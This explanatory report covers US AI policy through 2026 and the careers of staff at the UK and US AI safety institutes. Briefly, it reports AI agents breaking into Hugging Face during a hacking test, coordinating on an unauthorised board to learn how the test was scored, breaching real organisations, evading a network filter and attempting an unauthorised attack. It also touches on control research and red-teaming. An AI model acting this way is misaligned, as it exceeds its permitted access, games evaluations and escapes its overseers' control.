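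David Sacks, until recently the president's adviser on AI and a frequent critic of Anthropic, said that people should "take this seriously". He still suspected the company of scaring people as a tactic, but he judged the hacking danger "more on the real side". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and Wiles was receptive to his concerns, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Meanwhile, Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who had done the most to shape the administration's hands-off approach, were giving up their roles. In Kingdon's terms, a new problem had appeared just as the politics became more open to change.

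They didn't loosen very far. In May the White House invited technology executives to watch Trump sign an order on testing advanced models, then called off the ceremony after Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" to get in the way of America's lead over China.

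Trump signed a revised version of the order on 2 June. It lets companies give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and companies had pushed for 14, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing.

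Cameron (2026) treated the order as a reversal in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray called it the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment. Senator Bernie Sanders thought it did "almost nothing", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that officials would use a nominally voluntary scheme to gain control over how companies develop AI. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the order but wanted the government to have the power to block a dangerous release.

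Thierer's worry soon looked reasonable. Later in June the Commerce Department, citing national security, imposed export controls that required Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Bessent. Axios described the controls as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could extend to other companies. Trump had signed an order ruling out such a regime only weeks earlier.

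In August officials finished the testing framework that the June order called for. A White House official gave CBS News no details of its contents, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the tests are (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

### The agent incidents and the September accord

Mythos had raised fears that people would misuse a model, but the summer's incidents had more to do with loss of control. In July a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack after exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached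 three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, the Press Trust of India reported, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past a network filter, and paused other work with its most capable models.

Trump responded by asking for what he called "tremendous self-policing". On 29 September he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

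Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

- controls inside the company that monitor what models can do and whether they stay aligned, including whether they hack systems they were not meant to touch
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings

The government does not appoint auditors or prescribe a testing method, and the companies will develop the standards themselves. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors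 by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees are due to meet by the end of January.

### Did the window close?

For people who wanted binding safety law in the United States, the window closed. The one federal requirement to share test results lasted less than fifteen months. When a new problem arose in 2026, opponents stopped even a voluntary scheme in a single night and got it weakened before it returned. Leicht had predicted this kind of rapid regrouping, and Sacks's remark about "doomers" suggests that the reputation advocates acquired after 2023 still harmed them. By contrast, the EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety and report incidents.

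It is harder to say whether a window for such a law was ever open in Washington. Kingdon's theory is much better at explaining a success or failure afterwards than at measuring a window in advance. Leicht could call this window too small in late 2024 because he had seen what had failed to pass.

There is also good evidence that the window narrowed to national security. The main American measures compare as follows.

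| Measure | Date | What companies do | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | Share safety test results with the government | Yes, until January 2025 |
| Trump's order on testing | June 2026 | Offer access to top models up to 30 days before release | No |
| Export controls on Anthropic | June 2026 | Cut off foreign access to two models | Yes |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No |

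The only compulsory measure from 2026 in the table concerns which foreigners may use a model. In July, security officials also revived proposals to restrict Chinese models after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a strong one, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Even so, saying the agenda "narrowed" overstates how broad it had been. Half of the programme at Bletchley was about misuse for hacking and biological attack, and critics were already complaining that everyday harms had been left out.

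Loss of control also returned to the agenda. The June order barely touched alignment, but the September accord and the December commitments both cover it by name. The subject came back because agents had escaped their makers' control, not because anyone had made a better argument. But the administration would only ask for promises about control, while it was willing to compel a company over foreign access.

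The third possibility, that the institutions built in 2023 survived to be used in 2026, fits Britain well. The UK institute tested Mythos within ten days of its announcement. It called the model a "step up" over earlier ones and warned that others with the same abilities would probably follow. Hogarth had promised this kind of independent check. It is less clear whether the test changed anyone's mind in Washington, where officials were also hearing from Anthropic and from people worried about the banks.

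The American institute survived but was much weaker. Its director was holding technical meetings in Washington in June, but the order Trump signed that month left the NSA to decide which models to test and gave the institute's parent agency only a share in designing the tests. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the institute had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had also stopped publishing its research, and since August members of Congress had been asking why.

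Leicht's advice to build institutions first might not have protected the US institute. He himself noted that it was vulnerable because Biden had set it up as part of a contentious programme, and a new president could have changed its purpose even if nobody had proposed SB 1047. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some critics fear the administration will soften or bury the staff's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and perhaps more money.

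## What happened to those who joined the UK institute?

Most of the researchers who first led the UK institute's technical work have left. By late 2026, David Krueger, Yarin Gal and Geoffrey Irving had left their posts there, and Jade Leung had given up her full-time job. The reasons on record are personal or academic, and none of the four is known to have left in protest.

### A start-up under civil service rules

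In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said there was "no one in the government who could get it right" on AI. That September, Ian Hogarth quoted the remark in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report. Hogarth meant to prove Schmidt wrong by hiring AI experts "at start-up speed".

Hogarth, a technology investor, reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, led the civil servants on the team. Hogarth called the taskforce "a start-up inside government", but it was part of the technology department, and the Treasury controlled its spending in the usual way. Recruits had to follow the department's policy on conflicts of interest and the standard rules on the jobs officials may take after they leave.

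The hardest part was persuading leading researchers to join. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote in his second progress report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. He thought people were drawn to the companies by prestige and the chance to learn, as well as money. He could offer researchers a place on the first team in any G7 government able to test the risks of the most capable models. He also wanted them to have the resources they would have at a leading company, including computing power and deep access to the models.

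Academics could join without resigning, as Gal did, and the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, came on temporary loan. These arrangements let the taskforce hire quickly before the Bletchley summit, but they also made it easy for people to leave.

Permanent recruitment was slower. A company could take an AI researcher from application to first day in about a week, while British law normally requires a fair and open competition for civil service jobs. In 2024 the institute took the problem to the Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule and can make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes a pilot scheme of "Class Approvals" that let the institute hire a small number of people for certain kinds of role without a competition,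 provided they passed technical and behavioural interviews. After the institute reported on how it used the scheme, the Commission raised the number of exceptions it would allow. It has since offered the same arrangement to other public bodies.

Exceptions to fair and open recruitment let a department bring in specialist skills for a fixed period. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute advertised one post as "temporary (not fair and open)", for 12 to 24 months, and was also willing to fill it by loan or secondment. Some researchers who left after a year or two may therefore simply have reached the end of their contracts, though one advertisement doesn't show how many staff had similar terms.

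Peter Wallich, who advised on AI risk at the institute, lists several other obstacles in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Rigid promotion structures frustrated people, and hiding candidates' names from recruiters made it harder to spot someone with a rare specialism. Security clearance was slow and could exclude recent arrivals to Britain from classified discussions. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, but two common levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. An American researcher new to Britain could therefore start testing models well before he could discuss the results with everyone who needed them.

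### Salaries and allowances

Central government sets civil service pay bands, and the institute pays more than they allow by adding a "technical allowance" to the base salary. Researchers can spend the allowance as they like, but it doesn't count towards their pension. The salaries below come from the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 notice for technical staff. The last column shows the employer's pension contribution, which is 28.97% of the base salary.

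| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | about £21,600 |

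At the top level, the allowance is almost half the salary. If the pension contribution covered the whole £145,000, it would be about £42,000 instead of £21,600. The pay is still high by civil service standards, and the institute says these roles fall outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists.

Total pay may not have risen much. Before the institute changed its name, The Stack reported an advertisement for a head of safeguard analysis with a base salary of £54,710 and an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290, for a total of £105,000 to £135,000. Levels 5 and 6 cover the same range now. If the job belongs at those levels, the base has risen and the allowance has fallen by the same amount, which helps a researcher's pension but not their monthly pay.

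Pay was still a problem in 2026. The AI Security Institute advertised for an *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* to develop "non-standard reward approaches" and help recruit and retain "globally scarce talent". It described this work as a top priority for its director and chief technology officer. The post suggests that the institute could not keep its researchers through mission alone.

### Counting years of experience

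Hogarth measured the taskforce's progress by the combined years its members had worked on frontier AI. In February 2024 he called this total the institute's core performance indicator.

| Date | Cumulative years of frontier AI experience | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| September 2023 | Over 50 | Not given |
| October 2023 | 150 | Not given |
| January–February 2024 | 168 | 23 |
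| May 2024 | Not given | Over 30 |
| 2026 | Not given | Over 100 |

The team's total years of experience made its early growth look spectacular. Hogarth wrote in September that the government's capacity had increased by an order of magnitude in 11 weeks. This was true, but the starting point was Nitarshan Rajkumar's three years of experience. By the end of October, the Frontier AI Taskforce reported that it had tripled its research team's capacity. The team's total experience had also tripled, from 50 to 150 years, so "capacity" here may mean only that total.

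Adding up years of experience treats one person with ten years as equal to ten people with one year each. The total also doesn't show whether someone had worked on alignment or on making models more capable, and a part-time professor could add as many years to it as a full-time engineer.

Departures are also hard to see. Hogarth reported in February 2024 that the institute had taken on 23 technical researchers. If they were the whole team, they averaged about seven years of experience each. But in a later summary of the same report, the AI Security Institute describes them as 23 new researchers since October. The team's combined experience rose by only 18 years over roughly that period, which would be less than one year per recruit. Either the recruits had very little experience at the frontier, or departures offset some of the experience they added, or the summary is wrong.

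In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), Hogarth wrote that the team had more than 30 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. He also announced an office in San Francisco, where many of the people he wanted to hire already lived.

The current figure of over 100 technical staff is a better guide to size, though not a precise one. A May 2026 New York Times article, which appeared in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, put the institute's total staff at roughly 100, but the institute's own figure excludes its policy and operations teams. The September 2025 recount of the AI safety field listed 50 people doing technical safety work there. The institute has probably grown since then, and some of its technical staff may be engineers whom the recount's author would not have called safety researchers.

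### Krueger, Gal and Leung

Krueger joined to help plan the research programme before the Bletchley summit. Three months after the summit, Hogarth thanked him for "a brilliant six months" and announced that Krueger was returning to academia and advocacy. His job was narrow, so his departure looks more like the end of an assignment than a change of mind about government. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on AI's social harms who had joined only in October, left at about the same time, partly to concentrate on her other projects.

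Gal stayed longer and was still one of three research directors in May 2024, alongside Irving and the neuroscientist Chris Summerfield. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *About* page no longer listed him among its leaders, and the institute now lists him as a former research director. He had kept his Oxford post, so he lost much less by leaving than someone who had resigned from a company to join would have.

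Leung, whose background was in governance, rose furthest. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), she became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025 while still chief technology officer, and divided her time between Downing Street and the institute. Her new role went well beyond safety, as the government wanted her to help Britain "unlock the benefits" of AI and prepare for its effects. The AI minister later credited her with an AI agreement with Ukraine and with setting up AI Growth Zones around the country.

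Jade Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 because of what the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) calls "personal circumstances". She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, a different body from the one she had joined in 2023. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She is the only one of the four who moved from a technical post to a political one.

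### What the new name changed

When the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, its researchers had reason to wonder whether ministers still wanted their work. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change at a security conference in Munich and rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". The government also gave the institute a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new focus excludes bias and freedom of speech.

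Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. Hogarth went further and said its focus had been on security from the start, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*. Ministers had presented it somewhat differently in November 2023, when the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised research on risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. Bias did drop out, but some research on society survived. Summerfield was still a research director in June 2026, when the institute was studying how AI might influence people's views.

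Loss of control remained part of the institute's remit. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control". The following month, the institute published its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control.

Alignment research grew after the renaming. Five months later, in July 2025, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, with partners including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Irving called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). By 2026 the institute listed alignment as a separate research area, whereas Hogarth's testing plans of February 2024 had covered only whether models could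 deceive people or copy themselves. Nobody has published staff numbers for each team, so alignment could have grown and still become a smaller share of the institute. But the evidence doesn't support the idea that "security" pushed alignment researchers out.

### How Irving's job changed

Irving arrived as a research director and became chief scientist within months. In *Reflections on AISI* he gives a rough breakdown of his technical advice. At first, about 80% concerned safety cases and the rest covered everything else, from the statistics of testing to forecasts of AI progress. By the end, about 20% concerned one specialism, by then alignment, and 80% was broad advice to most of the institute's research teams.

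He had helped start a Safety Case Team soon after he joined, but the institute later split it up because different risks called for different work. Developers broadly agree on how someone might use a model to make a biological weapon, and they have safeguards against it, so the institute can test those safeguards by attacking them.

Loss of control is harder to test because people disagree about whether and how it would happen. When the institute began research on controlling misaligned systems, no developer had defences for it to attack, so one team of its researchers designed defences and another tried to beat them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced systems that monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, so the institute now has real defences to examine. Irving considers alignment "subtler still".

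Irving also found government easier to work in as time went on. He writes that when a team uses its freedom to produce results, people tend to give it more. He obviously liked working there and was trying to recruit his own successor when he wrote this, but the Civil Service Commission describes the same pattern in hiring. It gave the institute more room after seeing how it had used the first approvals. Wallich's complaints about promotion and clearance suggest that the improvement was uneven.

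### Sequent

Irving announced in May 2026 that he was leaving the institute for family reasons but would remain an adviser. In June he and colleagues launched Sequent, a nonprofit that brings together researchers from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small alignment research group. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered the launch in his newsletter, quoting the founders' claim that "alignment is not on track" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*). The founders have since renamed the nonprofit Resolution.

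Two of the other founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from the institute's alignment team, and more of the team followed. Resolution hopes to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Some will work from London, but its main office is in Berkeley. Each research director will choose a line of work, hire for it, and report to Irving.

The founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and that the companies' safety methods are reactive and come with no explanation of when they will fail. They want stronger reasons for confidence before anyone trains such a system. One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes acceptably low if training runs for long enough on enough data. Mathematicians have such proofs for some simple learning algorithms, but not for the neural networks behind today's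 models. The founders don't expect to close that gap completely, but they hope to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training closer to those assumptions.

The founders want to bring several kinds of theory together, and Irving's work on debate shows why. A theorist might prove that the two AI systems in a debate do best by being honest. The proof is useless if ordinary training never leads the systems to that strategy, and working out where training leads is a problem for learning theory, Timaeus's field. The founders plan to use AI for much of the research. They admit that this may not work in time, because a model's mistakes can be very hard to catch when the work depends on judgement. They also don't think any single line of research is very likely to succeed.

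Coefficient Giving confirmed a $160 million grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, and the rest depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs. The whole grant is worth about £120 million, compared with the institute's budget of £66 million a year for all its work. A grant that may last several years isn't directly comparable with an annual budget, but this one is large for one part of what the institute does. Resolution also pays well above the usual rates for nonprofits and universities, though it can't match the shares that frontier developers offer.

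The founders give two reasons for staying independent of AI companies. They might need to "yell" if they find that alignment is too difficult, and yelling is easier from outside. They also think company safety teams have settled on too few approaches. Neither is a reason to leave a government institute, which can also criticise companies and choose its own methods. Irving moved for family reasons. Holness-Tofts, Pfau and the others were more likely drawn by the chance to work only on alignment, with far more money and with Irving still in charge, but this is a guess.

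Irving's new group also reflects a change in his view of where research can happen. In 2023 he assumed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside a company. He now thinks that only some of it does, such as work that needs full-scale training or complete access to the internals of the newest models. He thinks the institute was sometimes valuable because it was part of the government and sometimes simply because it was a good independent research organisation, and only the second advantage can carry over to Berkeley.

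### Those further down, and those still there

Less public information is available about less senior staff. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads the institute's red team, which attacks models' safeguards to find weaknesses. He joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, so he is more a newcomer to the field than someone who moved within it. His team recently got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and it reports such findings to the companies so that they can fix the problems. Joseph Bloom, the former independent interpretability researcher, is a clearer example of a move into government, where he continued much the same research.

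Wallich, who was an adviser at the institute, is one of the few non-directors whose next job is publicly known. He isn't known to have done alignment research. He and a colleague developed training on advanced AI that has reached over 400 civil servants. He now manages research programmes at the Constellation Institute, an American safety nonprofit, where he is relaunching a fellowship for safety researchers. The government lost his skills and those of the Sequent group, but they all moved to organisations that work on AI safety.

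No turnover rate is available for the institute. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several employees were on sick leave with stress, according to a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*. Sources blamed low morale and burnout on a heavy schedule of testing unreleased models and fear of how fast the technology was advancing. One former employee said that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can create a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture. Those on leave were a small share of more than a hundred employees, but their experience was very different from that of Irving, who calls the institute his favourite job to date. As chief scientist, he could choose much of his work, so he probably had a better time than someone testing a model against a release date.

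The institute has also changed directors. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, was interim director in June. By November, de Zoete and Burnikell were signing as directors in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). In October, the institute's job board still listed openings for a research director and for someone on the alignment team to lead work on the risks of AI agents.

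Alignment remains part of the institute's work. In October its staff published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorised attack through other people's software during an incident at the institute. In a letter at the end of November, the directors warned that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Irving and his colleagues had given much the same reason for starting Sequent.

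## What happened to those who joined the US institute?

At least two alignment researchers took senior posts at the US institute. Paul Christiano became its head of AI safety in April 2024 and still worked there in September 2026, under a different president. Collin Burns took charge of the institute in April 2026 but held the job for less than a week. The institute had become much more political in the two years between their appointments.

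### The dispute over Christiano

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work on alignment. But the US government hired him to test models, which was closer to the project he had started at the center that became METR.

In March 2024, before any official announcement, VentureBeat reported that staff and scientists at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency that houses the institute, were threatening to resign if Christiano got the job. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism, and to longtermism, the view that humanity's long-term future should take priority, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also complained that officials had rushed him through the hiring process without telling anyone. The decision supposedly came directly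 from the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

The evidence for this revolt is thin. It comes from "at least two" anonymous people with direct knowledge of the situation, who may or may not have worked at NIST, and it doesn't include how many staff were threatening to leave. VentureBeat was also unsympathetic to effective altruism and had already written about a "widening web" of its adherents in AI safety and security. Nobody is known to have resigned over the appointment.

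Still, even a NIST scientist who didn't care what Christiano thought about the long-term future might understandably have objected. The agency's reputation rests on measurements that other laboratories can trace to a common standard and repeat. No such standard existed for testing whether a chatbot could help someone build a weapon. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, told VentureBeat that the institute was in "uncharted territory" in trying to test general-purpose models for hypothetical risks, and that he understood the scientists' apprehension.

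Kaushik nevertheless defended the choice. Biden's executive order had told NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI, and he called Christiano "extremely qualified" for this. Christiano's degrees are in mathematics and computer science, so the praise makes sense only as a claim about his skill at testing models, not his knowledge of weapons. Kaushik also saw nothing wrong with hiring someone quickly, because the order set tight deadlines. But he thought Raimondo should reconsider the appointment if it would drive out NIST's best scientists.

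Raimondo went ahead and announced Christiano's appointment in April, with endorsements ready from well-known people outside the department, according to Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024). Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, called him "precisely the caliber of expert we need". Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that hiring him showed the department would handle AI risks in a "sensible, neutral, and balanced way". The word "neutral" reads like a reply to the complaints from NIST, though an endorsement can't establish whether Christiano's tests would be fair.

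Christiano joined a leadership team under the director, Elizabeth Kelly. The U.S. Department of Commerce had named Kelly and the chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, in February. Besides running tests, Christiano was to advise on risk mitigations, the steps a developer should take after a test finds a dangerous ability. VentureBeat described his post as crucial but non-political. Unlike political appointees, who normally leave when the presidency changes hands, people in non-political posts can stay.

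### Why the institute was exposed in 2025

Kelly left in early February 2025, about two weeks after Trump took office. She had negotiated the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year, so neither body had a permanent leader when reports of mass dismissals at NIST appeared later in February.

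Most of the institute's staff were also easy to dismiss. On Trump's first day, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, sent agencies a memo suggesting that they consider firing probationary employees. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump administration on AI, explained in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that the government can remove these employees far more easily than others. Probation applies regardless of conduct to newly hired civil servants, people who have moved between agencies and sometimes people promoted into management. The institute was so new that virtually everyone there was on probation. Christiano had been in his job for about ten months, and probation usually lasts a year, so he was probably at risk too.

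The institute had so little money that it stayed small, and the loss of a few specialists could have ended a whole line of testing. In March 2024 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, announced up to $10 million to set it up. NIST was short of cash and was asking Congress for $65 million to carry out the main parts of Biden's order.

The institute also had no founding statute. The Commerce Department had created it on Biden's instructions, so the department could rename it, give it different work or close it without asking Congress. Trump's repeal of Biden's order left the institute in place but removed the main document explaining its purpose. In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, was still calling for a law to make the institute a permanent part of NIST, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

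### How many people did it lose?

The figure most often cited for the 2025 cuts, 500, was a forecast for all of NIST. On 20 February 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) relayed reports by Axios and Bloomberg that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of the agency's roughly 3,400 employees. Meyer thought the institute was "effectively done for" because nearly all its staff were on probation. Jason Green-Lowe, who by then ran the Center for AI Policy, said the cuts would bring trivial savings and do immense harm to national security.

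The institute survived. Ball wrote soon afterwards that the threat to it "did not come to fruition", and that the personnel office had amended its memo to clarify that it was not ordering agencies to fire anyone. He didn't say whether a few people had lost their jobs anyway.

Kelly left, and the Associated Press mentioned unspecified "departures" in November 2026, but nobody has published a count of the people who left. The September 2025 recount of the AI safety field put the institute's staff at about 10, but that was one person's estimate, and there is no earlier figure on the same basis to compare it with. This evidence supports neither the claim that the Trump administration emptied the institute in 2025 nor the claim that it left the staff alone.

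Ball wanted the government to keep the institute and give it more money. He thought the Biden administration had polarised the subject of "AI safety" by stretching the term to cover everything from biased algorithms to human extinction, so many people in Washington believed that the institute was trying to make AI "woke". He argued that most of its staff worried about catastrophic risks and that it had never published anything "woke". It also had no power to regulate, and it already had testing agreements that a replacement would have to renegotiate. Christiano's interest in catastrophic risks had reportedly alarmed NIST's scientists in 2024, but a year later the staff's interest in those risks was one of the better arguments for keeping the institute under a Republican president.

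### New names and new tasks

On 3 June 2025 the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, so his statement reflects the administration's mood more than the staff's work.

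Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists the center's new tasks. The center would agree on voluntary standards and testing arrangements with companies, and lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that might threaten national security, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry. It would also assess foreign AI systems, including for backdoors, meaning hidden weaknesses or behaviours that someone could exploit later.

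Christiano could have continued much the same work, because his 2024 job description already focused on national security. The larger change was in whom the institute served. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, notes that the old institute was supposed to advance the science of AI safety with academics and civil society. The new one was "industry's primary point of contact" in government. It was also supposed to defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation, which is closer to trade negotiation than to testing.

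Oduro, who works on policy at the research institute Data & Society, thinks the narrowing started under Biden. At NIST's first public workshop on the institute, in November 2023, organisers proposed a working group on society and technology. She asked that every group's work include civil society's concerns, such as bias and discrimination. NIST did not adopt her suggestion, and the society group later became a group on safety and security.

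Alignment research was not among the US institute's tasks in 2024 or 2025, so Christiano had no such programme to join there. The British institute took the subject up, which allowed Geoffrey Irving to return to his old field without leaving government.

The second renaming, in the autumn of 2026, changed less. The institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The president prefers the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence in general, whereas alignment researchers use it for systems far beyond human ability. NIST's *Super intelligence*, a 2017 web page that the agency revised on 30 September 2026, uses the term for ordinary research, testing and standards.

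### Collin Burns's four days

Burns worked on alignment at OpenAI, where he studied how a weaker supervisor could train a more capable model, and then moved to Anthropic. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked him to direct the institute. He would have been the first alignment researcher to lead it.

The Washington Post's account of Burns's departure, summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), relies on anonymous sources. Burns started work on Monday 20 April, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, asking him to resign in the afternoon. Officials were concerned that he had worked for Anthropic, which had been fighting the administration for months. Some senior White House figures had also not heard about his selection in advance.

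The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, published a milder account the same Thursday. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reported that Burns was still being onboarded when the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. An earlier version of the article said Burns would leave the institute, but The Daily Signal removed this without explaining whether he had ever formally joined.

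The two accounts are easier to reconcile on Burns's status than on who removed him. Much of the first week in a federal job is onboarding, so he could have been at work without being fully installed in the role. But in one account the White House forced him out because of Anthropic, and in the other the Commerce Department changed its mind for no stated reason.

Later reporting favours the Post's account. In June, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* also reported that the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign days into the job, and that some officials attributed this to the feud with Anthropic. The Associated Press wrote in November that the institute's director "was hired and then fired within days". Some of this reporting may repeat the Post's, but the Commerce Department's statement is also what a department would say if the White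 House had overruled it.

The feud was over Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". Yet by late April, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model. The administration would work with the company when it needed to, but it didn't want someone from Anthropic running the body that tests AI models.

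There is a reasonable case for that position, since a director who came straight from Anthropic would have overseen tests of his former colleagues' models and their competitors', and both Anthropic and its competitors might have doubted the results. But the government could have dealt with this before hiring Burns, by keeping him away from Anthropic's models or choosing someone else. According to Ball, Burns had already given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the post, which would have removed the most obvious financial conflict.

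Burns had also moved across the country. Ball wrote on social media that Burns's country had rewarded him with "a punch in the face", and called the decision "a dumb but predictable own goal". Ball had argued for a strong institute since early 2025, so he had his own reasons to be angry. He also didn't say how much the stock was worth. But the institute needed to recruit researchers like those at AI companies, who could see what had happened to Burns.

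### Chris Fall and the halt to publication

Fall had far more experience running government science than Burns did, but none of the posts on his CV was in AI safety. He had been acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research, director of the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, and a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. Just before he took over the institute, he was advising the deputy secretary of commerce, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

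Fall may not have had much control over the institute. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it around the time Fall arrived. They were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

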